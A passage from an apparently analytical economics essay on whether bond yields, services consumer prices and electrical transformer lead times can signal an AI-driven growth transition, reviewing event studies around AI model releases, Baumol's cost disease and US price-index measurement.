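| 2 years | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 20 years | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
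| 30 years | 0.10 | – | 0.07 | – | 0.76 | – |

The evidence is stronger with a window of 15 days on either side of a release. For all releases together, the probability is 0.02 or less at every maturity from five years up, for both Treasuries and TIPS. The evidence is weaker under the time-shift test, where the probability for Treasuries of five years or more is 0.03 to 0.09 with the shorter window and 0.15 to 0.19 with the longer one.

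Testing many maturities will produce some striking results by chance. After correction for this, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.04 for all releases with the shorter window and 0.13 with the longer one. For good-news releases alone, the longer window gives a p-value of 0.04 in the permutation test and 0.12 in the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed lower for six weeks.

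Over the shorter window, the 10-year TIPS yield tended to fall more when the date forecast on Metaculus moved closer, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Over the longer window, the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

Corporate bond yields followed the same pattern as Treasury yields. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, moved unusually only for short periods early in the window. Nvidia's shares are so volatile that an average rise of several percent could go undetected in a sample of thirty events, which may explain why news able to move the whole Treasury market had no clear effect on Nvidia's price.

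### The first version

An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), averaged yields over the 15 trading days before and after 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. It included the Chinese company DeepSeek and did not sort the releases by forecasts. Yields fell by an average of a little over 12 basis points.

That version also contains a result that surprised them. They had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, sometimes up and sometimes down, since that is how markets normally respond to important news. Instead the moves were of ordinary size but tended to go down. For the 30-year Treasury, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was 0.025 for the average change but 0.33 for the average size of the change regardless of direction. This makes it harder to believe that investors were learning a lot from each release. (The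 draft's figures for TIPS are identical to its figures for corporate bonds, to three decimal places, so one of those two tables must be a copying error.)

### What the fall would mean in the standard equation

If impatience stays the same, the interest-rate equation implies that a change in the real rate has three possible sources:

Δr = γΔg − ½γ²Δ(σ²) + Δh

Here Δ means "change in", and h now covers any extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

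Andrews and Farboodi apply a version of this equation to forward rates, the rates for future years that today's bond prices imply. They use TIPS and look at years 11 to 20, since AI may take a decade to have its full effect on growth. In their model, investors are unsure about the lasting growth rate, and this uncertainty compounds over time, so a rise in uncertainty would lower distant forward rates more than near ones. Forward rates fell by about the same amount throughout, so they conclude that uncertainty played little part in the decline.

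That leaves a fall of 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with an average date:

−0.098 = γΔg + Δh

If lower expected growth explains the entire fall in yields and γ is 2, then Δg = −0.098 / 2 = −0.049, so each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If a lower probability of extreme outcomes explains the entire fall, each release would have lowered that yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points.

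Multiplying these numbers by 30 gives a combined reduction of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth, which is most of the usual 2 percent, or of 2.9 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Unless that probability rose between releases, investors in late 2022 must have thought it was at least 2.9 percent a year, or 59 percent over thirty years. That belief should have put the 30-year real yield above 2.9 percent even without adding anything for growth or impatience, but the yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6 percent.

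Adding up the yield changes around releases may miss part of AI's effect, since investors also learn about AI between releases. Yields certainly rose at other times. Long-term Treasury yields were reaching multiyear highs in September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026).

Bond prices also provide direct evidence that extreme outcomes do not explain the whole fall in yields. After such an outcome, a dollar is worthless whether or not it is protected against inflation. If only the probability of extreme outcomes had changed, the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date would have moved in the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-linked ones (TIPS) at maturities of nine years and longer, though the difference was only marginally significant at the shorter end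 of that range.

The remaining interpretation is that investors came to expect lower growth, perhaps because they had hoped for better models. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, which is evidence against disappointment. Investors would also have had to be disappointed year after year, although repeated disappointment should eventually lower their hopes.

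It is also strange that yields do not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases and still rose by 0.5 points around bad-news ones. But nearly all of these increases came in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95 percent and had little room to rise, so it is weak evidence about the later releases.

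### How good news could lower yields

Several economists have proposed ways in which yields could fall because investors expect AI to succeed. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, the people who price safe bonds expect AI to reduce their income, so they save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the effect on yields is negative but muted at all maturities, even if firms adopt AI quickly. Andrews and Farboodi observed roughly this pattern of small falls across all maturities. The model also implies that investors will demand a much higher return for holding shares. That alone would lower share prices, but higher profits would raise them, so the flat share prices around releases are no evidence against the model. A better test would be to ask households that live mainly on wages how AI news affects their expected income and saving.

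A glut of saving could also lower yields. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that the gains from AI go mostly to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down, and this can happen even if consumption rises for nearly everyone.

Caballero's revised model does not fit the timing of the fall in yields, though. In a revised abstract, he argues that optimism first raises the real interest rate, because people must postpone consumption to pay for new capital, and that the rate falls once the capital is in place. If so, good news should raise short-term real yields and lower only more distant ones. But within weeks of the good-news releases, TIPS yields fell at every maturity, and two-to-five-year yields fell at least as much as long ones. A saving glut may well lower interest rates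 eventually.

The explanation based on government finances has the most quantitative support. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. Faster growth brings in much more tax and raises spending only slightly, so the government's debt becomes safer and its bonds more valuable.

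By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth raises the value of a $32.1 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion. The post gives two figures for the resulting fall in yields, 70 and 101 basis points. On either figure, a fall of 10 basis points around a release requires only about 0.01 points of extra expected growth. Over thirty releases, that adds up to 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is far more plausible than a loss of 1.47 points.

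However, the evidence on default risk does not support this explanation. Five-year Treasury yields fell around releases, but the price of insuring against a US government default over five years showed no lasting change. If Treasuries alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened on good news, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it widened only on bad news. They caution that AI news could also change the risk of corporate bonds, which would obscure the comparison. Kung and Paron expect lower inflation to account for almost two-fifths of the fall in yields, but the inflation rate implied by bond prices fell only at long maturities around good-news releases.

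Even if the fiscal explanation is right, the fiscal effect could not mask a growth transition for long. On the post's figures, half a point of extra growth would raise the value of the debt by about a fifth and lower yields by more than three percentage points. Changes that large are already doubtful, because a bond never pays more than it promises. Once investors regard Treasuries as completely safe, further growth cannot make them safer, and yields should rise with growth as usual.

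*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond investment firm PIMCO, cites the release study and concludes that AI may lower real interest rates in the medium term by encouraging cautious saving and improving public finances. However, Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that data centre investment is pushing rates up, though a decline in housing investment is offsetting this for now.

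### Open and closed models

All four companies in the main study keep the inner workings of their leading models private. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Adding these open-weight models gave a very different overall result in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025).

The sample covers 47 AI model releases, 24 closed and 23 open, with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones. When all the releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

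None of the explanations for falling yields directly predicts a difference between open and closed models. The two use similar technology, so their releases should affect expected growth in the same direction. Two untested ideas might explain the difference. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more companies to buy their own equipment with borrowed money. People may also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. That would fit Maresca's model rather well, because the people who price safe bonds would no longer expect to lose out.

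The rise around open releases is also the weaker half of the result. Its p-value for the 30-year Treasury is between 0.04 and 0.08, and in several robustness tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases is more reliable, with a p-value below 0.01, though it loses significance in some tests that leave out a few releases. Björkegren also divided the releases by the model's score, its distance from the best model at the time, and the movement of the Metaculus forecast, and divided the open releases by whether a Chinese company made the model. None of these factors made a consistent difference.

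The lack of difference by forecast conflicts with the 2026 study's main finding. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their models' weights, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the statistical evidence became weaker. The two studies share many dates, so they are not independent tests. There are also too few releases to tell whether openness or the forecast matters more.

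### Overlapping windows and other news

With only thirty releases, one unusual month could distort the average. For example, investors rushed into Treasuries after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis leaving out every combination of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell on good news in every case, but the fall was sometimes not statistically significant when they dropped two or three dates.

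They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. In another check, they chose their fake release dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, or Treasury auctions. The fall in yields on good news remained significant at long maturities in both cases. Yields also fell on good news in each of 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, although 2024 had only three good-news releases.

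The overlap is more worrying because it leaves very few ordinary days for comparison. Going by the study's list of dates, about nine in ten trading days between the first and last release lie within 30 trading days of some release. The regression can separate the overlapping effects only by assuming that all releases in a group affect yields in the same way and that the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that if the effects differ, the estimates mix them together. The shorter window has less overlap, which is another reason to trust its results more.

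The first version of the paper covered releases only through the end of 2024, partly because new tariffs and other changes in American economic policy began in 2025. More than half of the dates in the current version are from 2025. The extra releases were needed for a larger sample, but they came when many other things could also move bond yields.

The fall in yields also starts early, 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain a few days of this but probably not two or three weeks. Björkegren notes that a betting market on the release week of GPT-5 began to move only four days beforehand, though rumours about the model's quality had circulated for months. If leaks are not the reason, something else was lowering yields before the news arrived, and it may have continued to do so afterwards.

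The fall in yields around closed, good-news releases is thus probably a real pattern in these three years of data, but the case that the releases caused it is much weaker.

### Yields as an indicator of uncertain direction

The expected direction of long real yields, which once seemed clearer than that of most series, is now less certain. Good news about AI lowers these yields in several reasonable models, and there is at least some evidence that it does so in practice.

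The likelihood ratio gives a rough estimate of the loss. In the earlier example, interest rates had a 60 percent chance of rising during a transition and a 20 percent chance otherwise, a ratio of 3. Giving a one-third weight to models like Maresca's, in which the first chance is only, say, 10 percent, lowers the overall chance of a rise during a transition to 43 percent and the ratio to about 2.2. Someone who put the probability of a transition at 10 percent would then raise it to 19 percent after seeing a rise, instead of 25 percent. If yields did not rise, they would lower it to about 7 percent, instead of 5 percent.

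Small movements in yields are the least informative. A change of half a percentage point in either direction could come from changes in expected growth, the safety of government debt or saving, or from something unrelated to AI. A real yield well above 5 percent would still be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary, unless they doubted the government's ability to pay its debts.

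## Services CPI: what automation should do to service prices

Service prices could show more directly than bond yields whether machines are taking over service work, because yields depend on what investors expect, while service prices depend more on what the work costs now. For decades, services in the United States have been getting more expensive compared with goods. If machines started doing the work of accountants, teachers, nurses and mechanics, that trend should slow or reverse, at least for those services.

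### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol explained the trend in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Half an hour of music for a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and no invention has changed that. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen as a result. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would take other jobs. The same performance therefore costs more. This rise in the relative price of work whose productivity grows slowly is called the Baumol effect.

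In the simplest version of the model, labour is the only input and everyone earns the same wage, w. If an hour of work yields A_g units of goods or A_s units of services, competition pushes prices down to the cost of the labour:

price of goods = w / A_g

price of services = w / A_s

Dividing the price of services by the price of goods cancels the wage and gives the relative price of services, A_g / A_s. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in goods and 0.5 percent in services, services become about 2.5 percent more expensive each year relative to goods, or 28 percent over ten years. If productivity growth in services jumps to 6 percent, their relative price falls by about 3 percent a year, or a quarter over ten years.

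Wages are a better yardstick than goods prices for automation in services, because dividing service prices by wages gives 1 / A_s, which depends only on productivity in services. Suppose robots raise productivity growth in factories from 3 to 10 percent during a growth transition, while it stays at 0.5 percent in services. Services then become 9.5 percent more expensive each year relative to goods, so anyone looking for cheaper services as a sign of the transition would miss it. Relative to wages, services still get 0.5 percent cheaper each year. Once machines make goods without any workers, a fall in wages would make haircuts cheaper relative to goods even if people still did all the cutting, which could be mistaken for automation of haircuts.

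Baumol also concluded that if people keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, a growing share of them has to work in services, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero. The bottleneck argument about AI derives from this one.

### Nordhaus's test

William Nordhaus tested these predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using American industry data for 1948 to 2001. Across industries, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with about one point less of price growth, so customers received nearly all the gains from better technology. Industries with slow productivity growth also grew less in real terms, and as their share of the economy increased, they slowed overall productivity growth.

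Part of this result could come from how statisticians measure output. They usually estimate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index overstates price growth by one percentage point, measured productivity growth will be one point too low, and the industry will seem to confirm Baumol even if he was wrong. Nordhaus therefore repeated the test on industries whose output is easier to measure and got similar results. But the problem remains for law, medicine and education, and AI could make it worse.

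His averages also cover half a century, so they don't show how quickly savings reach customers. *AI Dark Output*, an essay by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, describes a provider of personnel services that replaces its staff with AI and still charges $10,000, so its profits soar. The provider can keep its price there as long as it has no serious competitors, so service prices may lag well behind automation.

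### When machines do half the work

Most services combine several tasks, and machines will probably not take over all of them at once. Suppose a tax return costs $200. Half of that pays someone to enter and check figures, and the other half pays someone to advise the client and take responsibility for the result. If a machine takes over the entry and checking at almost no cost, the price falls to about $100.

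That fall happens only once. The remaining $100 still pays for human work with slow productivity growth, so this cost rises by 2.5 percent a year relative to goods prices, and after 28 years the return is as expensive, relative to goods, as it was before the machine arrived.

The price keeps falling only if machines keep taking over more of the work. If they take over a fraction m of the remaining labor cost each year, the relative price changes by roughly 2.5 percent minus m. Machines must take over 2.5 percent of that cost each year to hold the price steady, and 5.5 percent to make it fall by 3 percent.

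| Year | Price without automation | Half automated at once | 5.5% of the remaining human cost automated each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 128 | 64 | 73 |
| 20 | 164 | 82 | 53 |
| 30 | 210 | 105 | 38 |

The price of a tax return would recover sooner if the transition were faster in the rest of the economy. If productivity in goods grew by 10 percent a year and wages kept up, the cost of the human half of the return would rise by 9.5 percent a year relative to goods, and the price would be back at its old level in less than eight years.

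Ordinary software has often caused a single large fall in the price of one service. It would be much stronger evidence of a growth transition if many services kept getting cheaper relative to wages year after year, because that would mean automation was continuing to spread to the remaining tasks.

### Why the whole index can keep rising

Suppose machines take over services that account for 10 percent of all spending on services, and the prices of those services fall by 10 percent a year. The other 90 percent still need people, and their prices rise by 4 percent a year. The whole index initially rises by 2.6 percent a year. If people keep buying the same quantities, the automated services make up only 5 percent of spending after five years, and the index then rises by 3.3 percent a year, even though the automated services are still getting 10 percent cheaper each year.

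The services that language models are most likely to affect have even less weight in the real index. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October, tax preparation belongs to a group of financial services that makes up 0.24 percent of the CPI. The weight of legal services is missing, but subtracting the weights of the other items in their group leaves at most about 0.4 percent. If tax preparers, banks and lawyers all halved their prices, the CPI would fall by about 0.3 percent, less than it rose in October.

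Adding medical care, college tuition, vehicle repair and personal care brings the total to about 10.5 percent of the CPI. Shelter accounts for 35.2 percent of the CPI, or 59 percent of services other than energy.

Unrelated price changes can easily outweigh changes in such small items. Mobile phone service became 5.9 percent more expensive in August 2026, which raised the index for services other than energy by more than 0.1 percent. Lawyers would have had to cut their fees by over a fifth to offset that increase.

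### The headline rate and the central bank

Even if AI makes production cheaper, the overall inflation rate may not fall, because the US Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates, aiming for 2 percent inflation.

Suppose AI lowers the prices of a fifth of everything people buy by 5 percent a year. The Federal Reserve can keep interest rates low enough for all other prices to rise by 3.75 percent a year, so headline inflation is a normal 2 percent. But after one year, the goods and services AI affects are more than 8 percent cheaper relative to everything else, and interest rates do little to change that. Relative prices are therefore a better indicator of AI's effect than headline inflation.

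In 2026 the headline inflation rate has mostly reflected energy prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for July put twelve-month inflation at 3.4 percent, or 2.5 percent without food and energy. Energy prices had risen 14.7 percent, adding roughly one point to the headline rate. By October, petrol cost 37 percent more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *US inflation rises 0.4% in Oct* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes this year's inflation to the war with Iran, tariffs and the data centre boom. Automation could be lowering costs in some industries, but the headline rate would not show it.

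### Whether AI will lower inflation

Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, believes that AI will let the economy grow faster without causing inflation. AI could do this by making workers more productive, which slows the growth of labour costs per unit of output. If wages rise by 4 percent and each worker produces 1 percent more, those costs rise by about 3 percent. If each worker produces 3 percent more, they rise by only about 1 percent, and firms can pay the same raises without raising prices much.

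Warsh also argues that a central bank that waits for higher productivity to appear in the statistics will keep interest rates too high for too long. According to SemiAnalysis, he said in December 2025 that anyone relying on the data would be late, and added, "So you're going to have to make a bet." Alan Greenspan made a similar bet as Fed chair in the 1990s.

The opposing argument starts with what AI costs to adopt. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who writes in his own name, sets it out in Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). He accepts that AI may eventually hold inflation down. What matters for prices, however, is whether productivity rises faster than the cost of adopting the technology. The longer version of the argument, by Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a standard equation,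 which in words is

inflation = λ × (cost pressure − productivity) + β × expected inflation

Cost pressure covers wages, materials, equipment and the strain of producing more than usual. Cost pressure and productivity are both deviations from their normal levels. The number λ measures how strongly firms pass higher costs on to customers, and β, which is a little below 1, measures how much they allow for future inflation when they set prices. If AI raises firms' productivity by 2 percent but chips, electricity and reorganisation add 3 percent to their costs, the term in brackets rises and so does inflation.

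Some evidence suggests that AI's costs came before its savings. Liberty Street Economics reports that six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power and specialised labour, and that higher memory chip prices are now reaching buyers of consumer electronics. Computer prices rose by nearly 10 percent in the year to September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected as higher prices extend beyond gas* (2026). Demand can also grow faster than supply, because households and firms that expect AI to make them richer may spend more before it has produced anything. High share prices make this easier.

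Other effects of AI could raise or lower firms' costs. Better forecasting might let firms meet a surge in orders without expensive overtime, but a firm that depends on scarce chips could pay more than before to meet the same surge. AI can help employers find workers, but it can also leave them with too many automated applications to sort through. Lenzu calls the net effect on the prices of labour and other inputs "theoretically ambiguous".

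Both sides could be right about different years if costs rise first and productivity later. They disagree mainly about how long the period of higher costs will last and whether to set interest rates in anticipation of its end. So far the Federal Reserve has not acted on Warsh's view. It raised rates in September 2026, and after the October price report investors expected another rise in December.

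The dispute is another reason to ignore headline inflation when trying to detect a growth transition. Early in a transition, inflation might be high because of investment, normal because the central bank keeps it on target, or low because productivity grows faster than the bank expects. All three are also common in ordinary times, so each has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds the index

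The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from about 22,000 shops, hospitals and other businesses in person, by telephone or online. Its collectors record the price of the same item at the same place each time. They do this for most items every month in the three largest areas and every other month elsewhere. The bureau then averages the price changes, weighting each item by its share of household spending.

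Unlike GDP, the main index is final when it comes out, apart from later changes to the seasonal adjustment. Sampling error is small for the index as a whole, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the monthly change in the CPI. A reported rise of 0.4 percent therefore almost certainly means that the prices the bureau sets out to measure rose by between 0.3 and 0.5 percent.

Housing is the largest part of services CPI and the least useful for tracking automation. The bureau gathers rents from about 6,000 homes. Most Americans own their homes, so it uses the rents of similar homes nearby to estimate what owners would have to pay to rent theirs. This estimate, called owners' equivalent rent, makes up 25.9 percent of the CPI. Rent depends mainly on land, existing buildings and what tenants can afford. In a growth transition, rents could rise quickly even as machines took over most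 service work, because incomes would soar while land stayed scarce.

Analysts often exclude rents and energy from services CPI, which helps, but the remainder still includes price movements that are weak evidence about automation. Air fares, which depend heavily on fuel prices, rose by 25.5 percent in the year to July 2026, while vehicle insurance fell by 4.5 percent. Business Standard reports that health insurance fell by 1.8 percent in October, its largest fall in more than three years, after the bureau brought in new industry data on premiums and benefits.

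Changes in quality are harder to adjust for in services than in goods. When a new laptop replaces an old one in the sample, the bureau can estimate the value of the extra memory and subtract it from the price. A visit to the doctor can't be broken into parts this way. If AI helps the doctor make a better diagnosis for the same fee, patients get more for their money but the index stays the same. The index also stays the same if a clinic replaces the visit with a chatbot that patients like less and charges the same fee. It could therefore overstate or understate inflation.

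### Work that leaves the index

Sometimes people stop buying a service because AI lets them do it themselves. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a basic will, whose price fell from $400 to $150 over thirty years and then to about 50 cents with AI. The price index may never record that last drop.

The bureau tracks a lawyer's fee for the same kind of will from month to month, and that fee does not change when a customer switches to a chatbot. The AI subscription, if the index covers it at all, is in a different category, and the bureau does not compare its price with the lawyer's. As spending on lawyers falls, the weight of legal services eventually falls too. The index then covers a smaller amount of expensive human work, but it does not include the drop in price that made the rest almost free.

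SemiAnalysis argues that legal prices may even appear to rise, because lawyers are left with the complicated cases. The average legal bill would rise for this reason, but the CPI tracks the price of the same service over time, which should prevent most of the effect. The CPI is therefore more likely to omit the fall in prices than to show a rise.

The essay is more convincing about the past. Legal services entered the CPI in 1987, and by September 2024 their price index had risen 4.6-fold. SemiAnalysis concludes that the index in effect follows lawyers' wages, with no allowance for productivity. Average hourly pay only a little more than tripled over the same period. If lawyers' pay had risen at the same rate, the figures would imply that an hour of legal work produced less in 2024 than in 1987, despite word processors and searchable databases. Lawyers' pay probably rose faster than average,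 which would explain part of the difference, but unmeasured productivity growth is a likely cause too.

The essay calls this missing production "dark output". Some of it replaces work that people used to pay for, like the will, and some is new. For example, an academic literature review that used to cost $2,000 now costs $2, so people order one before every project. This new work has no earlier price to fall from and adds almost nothing to recorded spending.

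One of the essay's examples overstates the loss. SemiAnalysis says that GDP falls by $9,990 when a company replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of AI that does the same work. But GDP counts only final products, and the personnel service is an input. If the company sells as much as before at the same price, GDP is unchanged. The supplier's contribution disappears, but the company's profit rises. Output does disappear from the statistics when a household stops paying a lawyer, because the household is the final buyer.

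The effect on measured inflation should be small at first. If half of all legal services moved to free AI and the index captured none of the shift, the true cost of living would be about 0.2 percent lower than reported. If half of everything in the six groups from medicine to haircuts moved in the same way over ten years, the index would overstate inflation by about half a percentage point a year. For comparison, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated in 1996 that the CPI was overstating inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year for other reasons.

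SemiAnalysis puts the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or speed up at $1.5 trillion. It says itself that this is exposed labour and not missing output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers instead of replacing them. (It also sells access to the underlying data.)

When firms stop hiring junior workers, average earnings rise even if nobody gets a raise, so service prices appear to fall relative to wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index avoids most of this distortion by holding the mix of jobs constant, so it is better to divide service prices by that index than by average earnings.

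### Missing prices

The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting survey data for October, according to its *Consumer Price Index* (2025) for November. Collection resumed in the middle of November, so most of that month's prices come from the second half, when many shops hold sales.

Because data for October 2025 are missing, prices for most items in October 2026 can't be compared with those a year earlier, and the October 2026 report gives no twelve-month inflation rate. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Federal Reserve economist quoted in The Korea Times, filled in the missing month with rough estimates and got a rate of 4.0 percent, or 2.8 percent without food and energy.

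The distortion in the rent data lasted longer because the bureau checks each home only every six months. It effectively assumed that rents had not changed in October 2025, and it did not return to the homes it had missed until April 2026. The shelter index rose 0.6 percent that April, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent in each of the previous three months, and much of the jump was probably a delayed correction. Anyone who took the winter's low service inflation as a sign of automation would have been misled by the bureau's assumption about rents.

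In 2025, before the shutdown, the bureau had already stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo and reduced its sample in other cities. The technical note to the October 2026 report still lists 75 urban areas, the number before the cuts, so it doesn't show how much collection the bureau has restored.

A smaller sample barely affects the whole index but can make the figures for a single service unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives a standard error for each item. For a one-month change, it is 0.09 percentage points for college tuition and 2.09 for tax preparation.

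### Exposed services in late 2026

The table shows price changes from July to October 2026 for services that AI or robots might affect, with broader groups for comparison. Some of the figures are not seasonally adjusted.

| Item | Share of the CPI | Price change over three months | Standard error of a one-month change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparation and accounting | under 0.24% | −2.8% | 2.09 points |
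| Legal services | at most about 0.4% | not published | – |
| College tuition | 1.3% | +1.8% | 0.09 points |
| Physicians' services | 1.6% | +0.4% | 0.18 points |
| Hospital services | 2.2% | +1.5% | 0.28 points |
| Vehicle maintenance and repair | 1.1% | +2.4% | 0.17 points |
| Haircuts and other personal care | 0.7% | +1.0% | 0.20 points |
| All services except energy | 60.1% | +1.0% | 0.06 points |
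| Goods except food and energy | 18.8% | +0.6% | 0.07 points |

The broad trend is easier to judge over the year to July than over three months. In that year, prices rose by 3.0 percent for services other than energy and by 0.8 percent for goods other than food and energy. Services became 2.2 percent more expensive relative to goods, close to the 2.5 percent in Baumol's example with slow productivity growth. Comparing July 2025 with October 2026, which avoids the missing month, gives a relative increase of about 2.1 percent a year.

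Tariffs and demand for chips have been raising goods prices, so even this gap is probably smaller than it would otherwise have been. An AI investment boom can therefore make services look cheaper relative to goods before it has automated any services.

US hourly earnings grew 3.5 to 4 percent in 2025. If they grew at about the same rate in the year to July 2026, services became 0.5 to 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. In Baumol's example of slow productivity growth, the fall relative to wages is 0.5 percent.

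Tax preparation is the only service in the table whose price fell, and it is one of the easiest to automate. But the standard error for a three-month change is around 3.6 percentage points if the monthly errors are independent, so the 2.8 percent fall could easily be chance. Few people pay for a tax return between July and October, so the spring figures will be more useful.

There was no consumer price for legal services in any of the three months. The natural substitute is the producer price index, which also covers what companies pay their lawyers because the bureau surveys sellers. SemiAnalysis notes that producer prices covered more than 70 percent of the service sector by 2009. But legal work has no standard unit. If a law firm reports its hourly rate and AI halves the hours a contract takes, the client's bill falls by half while the reported price stays the same. Fixed fees for standard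 documents would be a better indicator than either index.

Tuition and medical fees respond slowly for another reason. Colleges usually set tuition once a year, and public funding affects what they charge. Medical prices depend largely on insurer contracts and government-set rates. Physicians' fees rose 2.4 percent in the year to July, probably more slowly than wages, which is compatible with some saving on paperwork. Hospital prices rose 5.2 percent, though hospitals have just as much paperwork to automate.

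Vehicle maintenance and repair prices rose 6.6 percent over the same year, probably faster than wages. More expensive parts could explain some of the increase, but there is no sign that machines are making the work cheaper.

Haircut prices are a useful baseline because almost nobody is trying to automate haircuts. They should follow wages, and their rise of 1.0 percent in three months, or about 4 percent a year, suggests that they do. If prices for tax preparation, legal advice or tutoring consistently rose more slowly than haircut prices for several years, automation would be the most likely reason.

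The obvious place to look for the effect of household robots would be the price of cleaning and other domestic help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists domestic services and repairs of household items in its October report, but both rows are blank.

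## Electrical transformer lead times: a waiting list as a sign of physical growth

Service prices fall only after machines have started doing the work. Before that, someone has to build the data centres, robot factories and power plants and connect them to the grid. Every connection needs transformers, and buyers have to order the large ones years in advance. Longer lead times could therefore be an early sign of physical expansion not yet visible in GDP.

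The average wait for a transformer in the United States rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. AI is only one of the reasons, and a growth transition could eventually shorten the wait.

### What transformers do

A power line loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. The power it delivers is voltage multiplied by current, so at ten times the voltage it can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Utilities therefore send electricity over long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts and lower the voltage in stages before it reaches users.

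A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, which produces a voltage in the second coil. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns in the coils, so a second coil with fifteen times as many turns as the first raises 20,000 volts to 300,000.

Generator step-up transformers raise the voltage at power plants, including solar and wind farms. Power transformers, the large units in substations, connect lines of different voltages. Distribution transformers stand on poles or concrete pads and lower the voltage to the level that homes and businesses use.

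### Why supply is slow to expand

Factories cannot mass-produce large transformers because almost every one has its own design. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation for the US Department of Energy, gives an average of about 1.3 units per design and a maximum weight of around 400 tons. Even distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations. Engineers design each large unit's coils and insulation to suit the buyer's site. Workers then stack thin sheets of steel into a core, wind the coils largely by hand, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the result at high voltage. New engineers and winders take a long time to train.

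A transformer's core requires grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills process to align its crystals so that it magnetises easily in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer, according to the National Law Review. Other parts also have waiting lists. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through the wall of the tank. A factory waiting for bushings gains little from extra steel or extra winders.

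Manufacturers that want to expand also have to wait. An executive at Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer manufacturer, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that machinery for a factory can take two to four years to arrive.

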